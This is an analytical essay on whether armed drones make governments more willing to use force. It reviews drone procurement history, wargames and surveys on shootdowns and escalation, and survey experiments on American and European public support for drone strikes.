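The United States had long experience with armed drones when it attacked Iran, but it also sent crewed jets. It lost an F-15E fighter over Iran, and rescuers recovered the two crew members in separate operations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Friendly fire had already brought down three more F-15Es over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. The danger to pilots did not keep the United States out of the war, and these losses did not end its involvement. Fighting slowed with a ceasefire in April, but ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026) mentions new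 American strikes in July.

These wars show that risk to its own forces often does not stop a government that badly wants to fight. The risk may still have prevented other wars, because a list of wars leaves out those that leaders considered and rejected. Leaders may also accept the risk because they underestimate it or because they expect to win. Research on public opinion suggests that the expectation of winning can matter as much as the losses themselves.

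### Where American drones came from

If governments choose weapons to suit their goals, the weapons they buy should reflect the threats they face. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald tested this idea against the history of American mines, missiles and drones in their 2025 book *The Hand Behind Unmanned*. They found that buying weapons is, as Schneider put it at the Hoover event, "not strictly rational". The strongest influence was service identity, their term for each branch's idea of what it is for and how it should fight. The Navy, for example, turned a plan for an armed drone flown from aircraft carriers into a plan for a flying fuel tanker.

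Two beliefs also mattered. The first, as Coventry (2026) summarizes it in a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, was that technology advances in leaps that reward whoever moves first. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, spread this idea by teaching officers who later rose to senior posts. The second was that Americans will support a war only if few Americans die in it. Officers who had served in Vietnam learned this from experience, and Macdonald thinks that is why it lasted better than Marshall's idea.

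General John Jumper was closely involved when an American fighter was shot down over Bosnia in the 1990s and the Air Force mounted a complicated rescue. The episode led him to think seriously about uncrewed aircraft. Schneider, who joined the Air Force in 2005, was taught that public support for a war falls as casualties rise. The Air Force had kept teaching this even after scholars found that Americans tolerate losses better when they believe in a war and expect to win it. Schneider learned of that qualification years later, in graduate school.

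This history supports the policy view in that beliefs came before the machines. Schneider thinks that General Atomics, which brought the idea for such drones from Israel and invested its own money in them, would probably have failed without the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the history also undermines the idea that leaders choose weapons to fit the problem they face, because a president in a crisis chooses from weapons that other people ordered years earlier, often for unrelated reasons.

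Comparisons between states with and without drones are also hard to interpret, because a government's wish to avoid losses may lead it both to buy drones and to prefer operations that suit them. Threats can distort the comparison in the same way. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) found in *Droning On* that states facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones, and such states have more occasion to use force anyway.

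Suppose ten states face serious threats and ten do not. In a given year, half of the threatened states and a tenth of the others use force, whether or not they own drones. If eight threatened states and two safe ones own drones, 42% of drone owners use force on average, compared with 18% of the rest. Comparing the two groups would suggest that drones more than double the use of force, even though they have no effect on it.

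Unlike a threat, however, the wish to avoid losses should by itself make a government more hesitant to attack. If a government that fears casualties attacks often once it has drones, then the drones allowed it to act, even though it bought them because of that fear.

### Motives and options

The arguments for the policy view suggest that drones often replace other weapons and rarely supply a reason to fight, but drones could still lead to additional uses of force. In the earlier example, the ministers wanted the militia commander dead before they had any drones. Policy explains why they chose him, but they killed him that afternoon, rather than after some later, worse provocation, because they had the weapon. Cortright similarly argues that American leaders can picture intervening in distant countries because they have weapons designed for it.

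The best historical evidence of this kind comes from the 1990s, when the military offered Bill Clinton's White House plans to kill Osama bin Laden with long-range bombers, gunships, commandos or Afghan tribal groups. Clinton's officials rejected them all as too dangerous for American personnel, bystanders and relations with nearby states. Sarah Kreps and Micah Zenko, who recount these decisions in *Next Drone Wars*, contrast this caution with the later growth in drone strikes and conclude that officials are more willing to authorize strikes when no pilot is in danger.

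The rejected plans show that risk to one's own forces counted in an actual decision, alongside other risks. The contrast with later years is weaker evidence, because the attacks of 11 September came in between. If militants bombed the capital and the ministers then valued killing the commander at 20 instead of 10, they would approve even the commando raid, whose drawbacks they rate at 15. In 2001 the value of killing bin Laden rose and the armed drone became available within a month of each other, and the United States soon sent soldiers into Afghanistan as well.

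Defenders of the policy view can also make it impossible to refute by defining "policy" to include how many soldiers a leader is willing to lose. Policy would then explain both why the ministers refused the raid and why they approved the drone. The view is testable only if it means that goals and perceived threats determine whether force is used, and that danger to one's own forces rarely changes that decision.

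Records of internal deliberations could refute that claim if they showed governments repeatedly rejecting attacks because of the danger to their own people, then approving attacks on the same targets once a safer weapon arrived, with the threat and the goal unchanged. Scholars mostly expect such cases to exist. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, describes an emerging consensus that drones lead states to initiate conflict more often.

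Another test would be to see what a government does when it loses its drones or the base they fly from. If policy decides when force is used, the government should send jets or commandos instead and attack about as often as before, whereas many of the attacks should stop if the safety of its own forces matters. The United States was still carrying out drone strikes in Somalia when it lost a quarter of its Reapers in the war with Iran. A fall in strikes there would count against the policy view only if Reapers were in short supply, the militants remained as threatening as before, and crewed jets were available but not used.

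## The view that drones bring more clashes but less escalation

Critics of drones and defenders of the policy view argue mainly about the decision to use force. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who commands a squadron in the US Air Force Reserve, accepts much of the critics' argument about that decision and examines what happens next. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025), which develops an argument from a 2019 dissertation, contends that drones make military operations more frequent, but that each operation is less likely to grow into a larger conflict than the same operation with a crewed aircraft.

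The theory covers crises between states, short of war, in which a drone replaces a crewed aircraft. It therefore excludes most American strikes on militants, as well as Iran's shootdowns of American Reapers in 2026, when the two countries were already at war.

### How a drone could keep a clash small

Suppose two states claim the same strip of land. The first decides whether to send an aircraft over it. The second decides whether to shoot the aircraft down, and if it does, the first decides how hard to hit back. Lin-Greenberg expects a drone to change all three decisions, and the book gives three reasons why the clash should stay small.

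Drones' cameras provide better information, partly because flights can resume after a loss. The United States stopped flying over the Soviet Union after Soviet forces shot down Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane in 1960, but it kept sending drones over China after losing several there. Israel turned to drones in 1969, when Egyptian snipers were shooting at its observers along the Suez Canal. An intelligence major had cameras fitted to remote-controlled hobby aircraft, which brought back pictures of Egyptian trenches and communications cables.

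Israeli officials told Lin-Greenberg that drones have lengthened the "campaigns between wars", their term for the periods of low-level fighting between major wars, because Israel can strike threats before they require a large operation. However, these officials were judging their own policy. Lin-Greenberg also concedes that good intelligence can start a fight, for example by revealing where a rival keeps its missiles or that it has crossed a red line.

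Another reason is that a drone may offend the target's sense of honour less than a crewed aircraft would. The dissertation has little direct evidence for this, and some of its findings suggest the opposite. For the dissertation, 78 American officers read about an armed aircraft approaching a base and ignoring radio calls. The aircraft was a drone for half of them and a crewed jet for the other half. Shooting it down was acceptable to 51% of the drone group and 10% of the jet group. The officers were also more likely to cite hostile intent when the intruder was a drone (59% against 36%).

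Teams of planners who faced the same choice in a wargame behaved similarly. Those facing a jet wondered whether its pilot was defecting or had a broken radio, while those facing a drone were quicker to assume an attack. Lin-Greenberg calls this readiness to shoot "amplified aggression" and attributes it to the belief that nobody will fight over a machine. He allows that after a bombing, the victims' government may want to retaliate whether or not the aircraft had a pilot.

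The last reason, which has the most evidence behind it, is that losing a drone creates less demand for revenge. Governments retaliate out of anger and for practical reasons, such as deterring the next attack and protecting their reputation. Both motives should be weaker when nobody has died. A government that loses a drone can also pretend that nothing happened. The United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost over communist countries, even when its rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg suggests that if Powers's plane had been a drone, the summit Eisenhower and Khrushchev had planned for that month would very likely have gone ahead.

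### Evidence that drones bring more operations

The 78 officers in the dissertation also said whether they would advise an attack on a rival's chemical weapons factory. All of them read that the mission had a moderate chance of success and that the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the force sent. Only the type of force varied. Two of the 25 officers offered ground troops (8%) advised an attack, as did 8 of the 26 offered a crewed bomber (31%) and 17 of the 27 offered drones (63%). If governments behaved like these officers, about half of their drone attacks would not have happened with crewed bombers.

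Members of the public answered less consistently. Among 303 Americans who read the same scenario, 57% supported launching the attack with drones and 61% with ground troops, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lin-Greenberg then asked 1,609 others whether they approved of the government's plan, a more natural question for people who don't order attacks. When success was likely, 77% approved of using drones and 53% of using ground troops. But only 40% approved of a drone attack that would probably fail, so the odds of success mattered more than the danger to Americans.

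In a wargame, seven teams of people with military experience chose an aircraft for a reconnaissance flight along a tense border. Six sent a drone, and the seventh sent a drone together with a crewed aircraft. One naval officer advised, "Don't risk a life, send unmanned." Because every team had to send something, the game could show which aircraft planners prefer but not whether having a drone leads them to fly more missions.

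Archival records document some real choices between drones and crewed aircraft. In October 1969 Henry Kissinger asked Richard Nixon to choose among two types of drone and two crewed spy planes for flights over southern China. Only the drones are ticked on the form, although Kissinger had put the risk of losing one of the crewed planes, the SR-71, at virtually zero. Over Cuba, by contrast, Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers chose crewed aircraft because they thought drones were easier to shoot down and worse at reconnaissance, and they didn't want to reveal a secret technology. Crewed aircraft flew far more of America's Cold War reconnaissance than drones did.

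Nixon stopped both manned and drone flights over China in 1971, as relations improved. His staff had worried that an incident could wreck the opening to Beijing, and they evidently thought even drone flights were too risky to continue.

### Seven wargames about a lost aircraft

The best-known evidence for restraint comes from a second scenario in the same set of wargames, which Lin-Greenberg described in a 2022 article. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience, about half of whom had worked with drones or air defences, to seven teams of three to five. Each team played American military planners in a fictional country, Dakastan, which was in a territorial dispute with neighbouring Katunia. Katunian forces shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell on Katunia's side of the border. Each team had 30 minutes to draw up a response.

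Four teams read that they had lost an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that they had lost a crewed MC-12 aircraft and all four people on board. None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, and all three of the others did.

All four drone teams responded. One asked for a diplomatic condemnation and moved later flights away from the border. Another threatened sanctions, planned fighter escorts and warned that it would answer the next attack with force. A third put American forces on alert and flew another reconnaissance mission, and the fourth staged a show of force. Of the teams that had lost a crew, one chose to hit a single missile launcher from outside Katunian airspace, and another chose to hit aircraft hangars because it expected few people to be inside.

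The teams' moods also differed. A player who had lost a drone joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" and his team agreed that it was not going to war over a Predator. A colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the teams mostly discussed deterrence and reputation. Only two talked of punishment, and three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would make the United States look irresolute, which Lin-Greenberg had not expected. The games therefore support practical explanations for restraint better than explanations based on anger.

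With so few teams, the result could be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that they were exactly the three that lost a crew, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven.

That figure depends on two borderline cases. One of the three striking teams planned no retaliation as such and meant to attack Katunian forces only if they got in the way of recovering the bodies. If that team isn't counted, two teams planned strikes, and the probability that both would be crewed teams by chance is one in seven. One of the drone teams at first agreed to destroy the missile site, then settled for a show of force. If it had kept to its first plan, four teams would have planned strikes, and the probability that they would include all three crewed teams by chance is about one in nine.

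The design also limits what the games can show about escalation. No live opponent played Katunia, so nobody learned whether a strike on a launcher would have led to war or whether a show of force would have invited another attack. The lost aircraft was unarmed and flying over an ally's territory, and the Predator was old and cheap, at about $4 million compared with $17 million for an MC-12. The players planned for a military commander, while in a real crisis a president facing an election might well decide. Everyone on board the MC-12 died, so the games can't separate the effect of those deaths from the effect of having had people on board.

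### What surveys add

Lin-Greenberg's surveys varied what happened to the pilot. The 78 officers surveyed for the dissertation read that a rival had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace, and they chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. Twelve of the 21 officers who read that the pilot had died chose the airstrike, as did 5 of the 19 who read that the enemy had captured the pilot, 6 of the 19 who read that American forces had rescued the pilot, and 4 of the 19 who read that the aircraft was a drone.

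The pilot's death explains most of that pattern. The difference between responses to losing a drone and losing a jet whose pilot survived amounts to one or two officers, although the average response on the five-step scale was also stronger for the jet. The 2022 article repeated the exercise with 158 officers and again found milder responses to losing a drone, even compared with losing a jet whose pilot survived. Lin-Greenberg concludes that officers see crewed aircraft and drones as different kinds of thing. Still, one in five officers in the smaller survey would have bombed the missile site in response to the loss of a drone.

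*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald 2017), published by CNAS, reports a survey that covered all three decisions in a clash with the same respondents. They imagined a territorial dispute involving their own country or a close ally, with half reading only about drones and half only about crewed aircraft. In a sample of 259 Americans recruited online, almost 52% approved of sending drones into the disputed territory when each had a 50% chance of not coming back, and clearly fewer approved of sending crewed aircraft. If the other side sent the aircraft, 72% approved of shooting down a drone and 45% approved of shooting down a crewed plane. If the other side had shot down a drone of theirs, 23% would retaliate against its next aircraft, compared with 64% if it had shot down a crewed plane.

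A group of 656 people with more knowledge of military affairs, nearly half of them with military service, answered in much the same way. The 263 Indians in the survey also preferred to send drones, but their answers about shooting down aircraft and retaliating hardly depended on whether anyone was on board, and they were much more willing than the Americans to retaliate over a drone. CNAS suggests that long experience of clashes in Kashmir may explain this. If so, the restraint that Americans report may be weakest between neighbours with an active dispute, where small clashes are most dangerous.

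### Shootdowns outside the laboratory

Lin-Greenberg compares two shootdowns, a month apart, involving the same two states. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed across its border, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. In November Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent a warship with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions on Turkey and stopped its citizens from holidaying there.

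Russia responded very differently to the two incidents, but they differed in more than whether a pilot was aboard. The jet was the second Russian aircraft that Turkey had shot down in two months, and Moscow could not plausibly deny that it was Russian. Even after losing the jet, Russia did not attack Turkey itself.

In June 2019, Iran shot down an American drone that cost about $130 million. Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been on board and said this made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack, but it had come close to launching an airstrike. Trump wrote on Twitter that he had called the airstrike off ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him that 150 people would die, because he thought that out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed drone. The absence of a crew seems to have helped prevent the strike, although Trump had still prepared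 one.

Losing a crewed aircraft does not always bring retaliation either. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a Navy reconnaissance plane in 1969. Nixon considered airstrikes and sent a large force to the region, but he ordered no attack, probably because of the war in Vietnam. Kennedy also ordered no attack in 1962 after Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2. In Lin-Greenberg's Cold War cases, losing a crew often raised tension and brought leaders closer to using force, but it less often led them to use it.

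Drones seem to get shot at more than crewed aircraft. In 2017 Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone deep inside its territory, after letting earlier crewed intruders go, and Iran's government made no public comment. In 2025 Russia frequently flew drones into NATO countries, which typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat, according to MIT News. None of these incidents led to a wider fight.

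### Cheap threats and frozen conflicts

A government can also use drones to threaten. The usual theory holds that a threat is more convincing when it requires a sacrifice, because a government that was bluffing would not make one. Sending troops to a border, for example, shows that a government is serious. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that in a long conflict, a government's ability to keep fighting matters more.

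Suppose a government wants its neighbour to stop sheltering militants, values that goal at 10, and threatens airstrikes every month until the neighbour complies. If its losses and expenses come to 2 for each month of strikes with crewed jets, they will equal the value of the goal after five months, and the neighbour can hope to wait it out. If drones cut them to 0.2 a month, the government could continue for more than four years. The neighbour may then do better to give in at once, in which case the drones prevent the strikes.

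Zegart limits the claim to states with armed drones that confront opponents without them, and to future drones that perform like fighter jets. According to Stanford's summary, the evidence comes from surveys of 259 foreign officers who attended two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. Their answers show which threats experienced officers find believable, but not whether governments give in to such threats.

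This conflicts with Gartzke's view that a government risking only machines reveals little about its resolve. Which view is right depends on what the threat requires. If drone strikes alone can do enough damage to change the neighbour's mind, the government only has to prove that it will keep sending drones. If success would eventually take soldiers, its willingness to lose drones is almost no evidence that it will send soldiers. A believable threat also has the drawback that appeared in the bargaining model, since a government that expects few losses from fighting will tend to demand more.

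The political scientist Jason Lyall is more pessimistic. According to Lin-Greenberg, Lyall argued in 2020 that drones make it easier to escalate frozen conflicts, in which the fighting has stopped without a settlement. In his view, cheap drones that support ordinary forces help a state threaten punishment and give it a reason to break the stalemate. Azerbaijan's war over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020 fits his argument.

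Lyall and Lin-Greenberg could both be right, because Lin-Greenberg compares a drone with the crewed aircraft it replaces, while Lyall is concerned with drones that make a whole army stronger. In the bargaining example, A had a 60% chance of winning and would lose 15 by fighting, while B would lose 10. Suppose drones raise A's chance to 90% without saving any of its soldiers. War is now worth 90 − 15 = 75 to A. If B has not seen the drones in action and still puts A's chance at 60%, it will concede no more than 70, so no deal satisfies both and they fight. The drones cause this war by making A stronger, without changing the risk to A's own forces.

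### When more clashes add up to more wars

The expected number of wars is the number of clashes multiplied by the chance that each one becomes a war. Suppose two rivals with crewed aircraft have 10 clashes in a decade, each with a 5% chance of leading to war. That makes 0.5 wars a decade on average. If drones raise the number of clashes to 40, the chance per clash has to fall below 1.25% for the rivals to be safer than before. At 1% they can expect 0.4 wars a decade, but at 2% they can expect 0.8, even though each clash is less than half as dangerous as before.

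Nobody knows the real figures, but the surveys allow a rough check on part of the chain. If governments acted as the respondents said they would, 100 flights into a rival's airspace would turn out as follows.

| Survey and type of aircraft | Shot down | Owner retaliates with force |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg's officers, drone | 51 | 11 |
| Lin-Greenberg's officers, crewed | 10 | 6 |
| CNAS's American public, drone | 72 | 17 |
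| CNAS's American public, crewed | 45 | 29 |

For the officers, retaliation means an airstrike on the missile site. Their row for crewed aircraft assumes that the pilot died, which is the assumption that makes retaliation most likely in the survey. For the public, retaliation means shooting down the rival's next aircraft. The officers' rows are only illustrative because they come from questions about two different scenarios.

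The two surveys differ on whether a drone flight is less likely than a crewed one to end in retaliation. In the CNAS survey it was, because respondents were so much more reluctant to retaliate for the loss of a drone. Lin-Greenberg's officers were also more reluctant, but they were five times as willing to shoot down a drone as a crewed aircraft, which made retaliation more likely overall. On the CNAS figures, drones would reduce total retaliation only if they increased the number of flights by less than about three-quarters. But in the question about the chemical weapons factory, the use of drones doubled the share of officers willing to launch a mission.

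A single airstrike on a missile site still falls far short of war, and retaliation for a lost drone may well be milder than retaliation for a dead pilot. But Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could weaken restraint, soonest in states with few drones to spare. Each clash would then become more likely to lead to war as clashes became more frequent.

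## Whether the public backs more strikes when no troops are at risk

Critics who see a moral hazard in drones assume that voters restrain their leaders largely because voters dislike losing soldiers. If so, voters should support more strikes when no soldiers are in danger. Most research on this comes from the United States and uses survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of the same story.

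### Casualties and the prospect of winning

Casualty sensitivity is how much public support for a military operation falls as a country's own losses rise, or as people come to expect losses. The political scientist John Mueller found it in polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Support fell sharply after the first losses and more slowly later. Mueller estimated that support dropped about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 lowered it as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000. One possible reason is that lukewarm supporters give up early, leaving only the more committed. If the first losses matter most, preventing them should help a government keep public support more than reducing heavy losses would.

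Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued that the expectation of success matters more to public support than casualties do. In their experiments on an imaginary intervention in Yemen, a fairly good chance of success could be enough to sustain support, and casualties reduced it only when they were quite high. When they asked Americans how they judged progress in Iraq, fewer than 5% named the number of American casualties, which suggests that people don't just count low casualties as success. Adam Berinsky, another political scientist, suspects that the influence partly runs the other way, because people back a war when their party's leaders do and then expect it to go well.

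Even the best-known example of casualties turning the public against an intervention is doubtful. The sociologist James Burk found that American support for the intervention in Somalia had fallen before the 1993 battle in Mogadishu, in which 18 American soldiers died and which is usually blamed for the loss of support.

These studies mostly concern wars already under way. Survey experiments can measure support for starting a war by describing an attack that has not yet happened.

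### Drones, jets and paratroopers

For their main experiment on casualties, Walsh and Schulzke wrote a mock news story about a planned American attack on al-Qaeda camps in Yemen. One group read that drones would carry out the attack, with no risk to American personnel. Another read that aircraft would drop bombs and that the militants probably had no weapons that could reach the aircraft. A third read about an assault by paratroopers. Everyone then rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and on 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

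Drones were a little more popular than paratroopers. In the representative sample, the odds that someone would give the highest rating were 28% lower for paratroopers, after allowing for party, age and other traits. If 40% of people would definitely carry out the attack with drones, about 32% would do so with paratroopers. Because of sampling error, the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 46%. In the Mechanical Turk sample, the odds were about 35% lower.

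Neither sample clearly preferred drones to jets. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that Americans are used to controlling the skies and regard all air war as fairly safe for their own side. If that is right, buying drones gains a government that already has jets little extra public support for attacking militants. The preference for drones could grow if pilots began to die regularly. In a later experiment, drones drew more support than jets for some goals, most clearly when the target was a state that threatened oil tankers, even though respondents were told that the pilots would be in little danger.

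Respondents expected more American casualties from paratroopers than from drones, but about the same chance of success and the same risk to civilians. This suggests that they preferred drones because drones protect soldiers. But the drone story had already mentioned that no Americans would be at risk, which may have led respondents to expect fewer American casualties from drones.

Another of the book's experiments did not mention American casualties. Respondents compared pairs of attack plans that differed in weapon, target, goal, chance of success, risk to civilians and international backing. They again preferred drones to ground troops and saw little difference between drones and jets. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to attack at all, but both ranked ground troops below drones. A better chance of success and a high risk to civilians each changed people's choices more than switching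 from ground troops to drones did.

### Drones help most where the cause matters less

Walsh and Schulzke also varied the goal of the attack. Some people read about a plan to kill al-Qaeda leaders before they could strike the United States, while others read about protecting oil tankers from Yemen's missiles, saving a friendly government from rebels, or stopping an army from killing ethnic minorities. Attacking al-Qaeda with ground troops was more popular than a drone strike for any of the other goals, so people seem willing to risk soldiers for something they care about.

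Using drones instead of ground troops raised the likelihood of approval by 15 to 20 percentage points for the three less popular goals, and by about half that for counterterrorism. Walsh and Schulzke stress that the goal matters more than the weapon, but these results also give critics some support. Drones raised approval most for operations on which Americans were least willing to risk soldiers, which are the ones a lower threshold should make more likely. However, the United States has used drones mostly against militants, where their effect on opinion was smallest.

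### A test of moral hazard

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether people might still be reluctant to use drones when force is unnecessary. They described to respondents an American plan to help Iraqi troops defend an important bridge against militants, using drones, jets or ground troops. Half the respondents read that the secretary of defence had found the decision to attack easy because the alternatives were unlikely to work, and the other half read that it had been difficult because the alternatives were likely to work.

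Walsh and Schulzke reasoned that if drones create a moral hazard, good alternatives to attacking should reduce support for a ground attack but not for a drone strike, which puts none of the country's own soldiers at risk. They found that good alternatives reduced support for all three kinds of attack they studied, including drone strikes.

| Type of attack | Effect of good alternatives | Standard error | Fall in the odds of a more supportive answer | Respondents |
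|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strike | −0.666 | 0.200 | 49% | 381 |
| Air strike | −0.462 | 0.193 | 37% | 387 |
| Ground troops | −0.791 | 0.199 | 55% | 379 |

The effects are coefficients from an ordered logistic regression, a method for analysing ranked answers such as "somewhat support" and "strongly support". Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones do not make Americans more supportive of unnecessary force and that the fear of moral hazard is overstated.

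This evidence is weaker than it looks. The effect of good alternatives is clearly different from zero for both drone strikes and ground attacks, but the moral hazard argument depends on whether the effect is smaller for drones. The difference between the two effects is 0.125, with a standard error of about 0.28 (√(0.200² + 0.199²)). The results are therefore compatible with good alternatives mattering much more for ground attacks (by up to 0.68) or somewhat more for drone strikes (by up to 0.43).

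With an error of that size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.79, which is the entire effect of good alternatives on support for ground attacks. It could therefore reliably detect moral hazard only if drones made people completely indifferent to the alternatives. Detecting a case in which alternatives mattered half as much for drones as for ground attacks would have required about 1,500 respondents for each type of attack instead of 380.

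People can also be less willing to back force when good alternatives exist and still support more drone strikes. Suppose support for a ground attack falls from 55% when the alternatives are bad to 40% when they are good, and support for a drone strike falls from 70% to 55%. Good alternatives lower support by 15 points in both cases, but only the unnecessary drone strike keeps majority support. Walsh and Schulzke had predicted that drones would win more support than other weapons when peaceful alternatives existed. They write that support was roughly the same for all three weapons, but their regressions don't test that prediction because they compare good with bad alternatives separately for each weapon.

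The alternatives in the story were to drop weapons to the Iraqi troops or fly in more Iraqi troops, so there would still have been a battle for the bridge, with Iraqis taking the risks. Respondents were largely choosing who should fight. Half of the respondents also learned from the secretary's remark that a senior official had doubts about the attack, which could have reduced support by itself.

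The design built on studies by Aaron Hoffman and colleagues, in which people supported war less when they learned that diplomacy might work. According to Walsh and Schulzke, those studies also found that lower expected casualties made force more appealing even when respondents knew of peaceful alternatives. This finding is closer to what critics of drones fear, although the studies were not about drones.

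### What people read into the choice of weapon

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes a general problem that all these experiments face. Two versions of a story are "information equivalent" if they differ only in the feature under study and leave readers with the same beliefs about everything else. Many experiments fail this test. For example, telling readers that an imaginary country is a democracy also changes where they think it is.

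The choice of weapon can mislead in the same way. Someone who reads that the government will send paratroopers may expect a longer war, while someone who reads that it will send drones may assume that officials thought the area too dangerous for soldiers. Their answers then reflect those guesses as well as the danger to American personnel.

In the design Walsh had used with Schulzke, the choice between drones and ground troops could have led readers to infer something about the enemy or the government's plans. McDonald and Walsh (2020) tried to remove this problem in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. In three new experiments, they led readers to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for the attack no longer differed between drones and ground troops.

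This is a serious problem for the claim that soldiers' safety makes the public more willing to use force, especially as one of the original authors helped produce the result. Safety may still have an effect, because the original difference was small and a new experiment could have missed it. But the earlier preference for drones may have come largely from what readers guessed about the conflict. The 24-point gap between drones and ground troops in Lin-Greenberg's survey of the American public may have the same problem, since those respondents were also judging a weapon the government had already chosen.

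Real voters, however, seldom hear that the weather decided how their country would attack, so they make guesses like those of the readers in the original experiments. The original results may therefore better predict how the public would react to a real announcement, while McDonald and Walsh's results better isolate the effect of the soldiers' safety.

### When people choose the aircraft themselves

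For CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), Schneider and Macdonald asked 2,148 Americans in November 2015 to choose between a crewed air strike, an uncrewed one, either or neither. Uncrewed aircraft were the choice of 58% when the enemy had strong air defences, but of only 23% when the enemy could not threaten the crews. In the second case, many more people chose crewed aircraft or accepted either kind.

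The share who wanted no strike hardly changed, which is consistent with people simply switching aircraft when pilots were in danger. But drones were an option in every version, so the survey cannot show what people would have chosen without them. Some of the 58% might have sent jets, while others might have preferred not to strike. Finding out would have required a version in which only crewed aircraft were available.

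In the same survey, respondents tended to reject both kinds of strike when the objective was of low value to national security. This is evidence against the idea that drones make Americans willing to attack for trivial reasons. It seems to conflict with the finding that drones helped most with less popular goals, but both could be true. In the earlier example, the government used drones only against targets worth more than 3. An objective described in the survey as low-value may fall below that threshold, while protecting oil tankers or stopping a massacre falls above it.

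Respondents also chose between drones and crewed aircraft for strikes on ten real or possible targets, such as Islamic State in Syria and nuclear facilities in Iran. On average, the share choosing only drones was 15 points higher than the share choosing only crewed aircraft. Since people who answered "either" would accept both, drone strikes had about 15 points more support. CNAS estimates that drones may add 10 to 15% to approval. The true gain is probably smaller, because some people who chose drones would have accepted crewed aircraft if drones had not been available.

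The gap was similar in the other CNAS survey described above, in which approval for sending aircraft into disputed territory was ten points lower when the aircraft had crews. It was smaller among the experts and the Indian respondents. The experts may have been less reluctant to risk crews because so many had served in the military.

Many Americans knew little about the weapons they were choosing. In the 2015 CNAS survey, 54% could not identify the Predator as an armed drone, and 21% thought the F-16, a piloted fighter jet, was uncrewed. Most wrongly believed that drones were more precise than crewed aircraft and more likely to survive against strong defences. Part of the preference for drones may therefore come from mistaken ideas about what they can do.

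### Civilian deaths

Danger to civilians can outweigh the appeal of drones. When civilians were near the target, 25% of the CNAS respondents chose crewed aircraft and 16% chose drones, the only scenario in which crewed aircraft were more popular. Respondents were also twice as likely to reject both kinds of strike as when no civilians were nearby.

Poll questions usually omit the risk to civilians. In February 2013, Gallup found that 65% of Americans supported drone strikes against terrorists overseas. Kreps tested how much such results depend on the wording of the question, and reported in Good Authority that mentioning harm to civilians reduced support by 23 to 25 points. That drop is larger than most estimates of how much support drones gain by protecting soldiers. *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, which reports four experiments in the United States and Britain,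 also found that support fell as the civilian death toll rose.

In 2013, Walsh and Schulzke ran an experiment that separated the effect of precision from that of crew safety. Participants read about strikes on insurgents in Pakistan by drones, equally precise crewed aircraft, or aircraft dropping less accurate bombs. On a four-point scale where 1 meant strong approval, the drone strikes averaged 2.36 and the precise crewed strikes 2.32. The less accurate bombing averaged 3.01 or 3.14, depending on the share of civilians among those killed in similar attacks. Participants evidently cared about precision and hardly at all about whether a pilot was on board.

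Respondents then learned that the attack had killed civilians. Satisfaction fell noticeably among those who had read about precise weapons but barely changed among the others, who had expected such deaths. Governments that advertise drones as precise may therefore make the public less forgiving when a strike kills civilians. Respondents also wanted to pay the victims' families more after a drone strike (about $30,000) than after an equally precise strike by crewed aircraft (about $27,000).

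In another experiment in the book, people read about drone strikes on insurgents in Yemen. Doubts about whether all the victims would be combatants reduced support more than learning that the insurgents did not threaten the United States. In a March 2021 survey, Lushenko (2022) found that Americans' views of a strike's legitimacy depended on its purpose and on whether one country or several together set the rules for protecting civilians.

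This evidence counts against the critics' claim that nothing replaces soldiers' deaths as a restraint, but only if voters hear about harm to civilians, as participants in these experiments did.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusual in how much they approve of their country's drone strikes. A 2012 Pew Research Center poll of 21 countries, reported by Zenko, found widespread opposition to them. But people outside the United States were judging another country's strikes, so the poll is weak evidence of how they would feel if their own government had armed drones and its own soldiers to protect.

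Alparone and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, published in *Foreign Policy Analysis*. They surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany across four surveys, adapting American studies by Kreps and by Walsh and Schulzke. Presenting drone strikes as an ethical and moral issue reduced support for them. Information about the lower risk to soldiers had no significant effect on support compared with traditional military operations. These results give critics little reason to think that European voters would demand more strikes once soldiers were safe.

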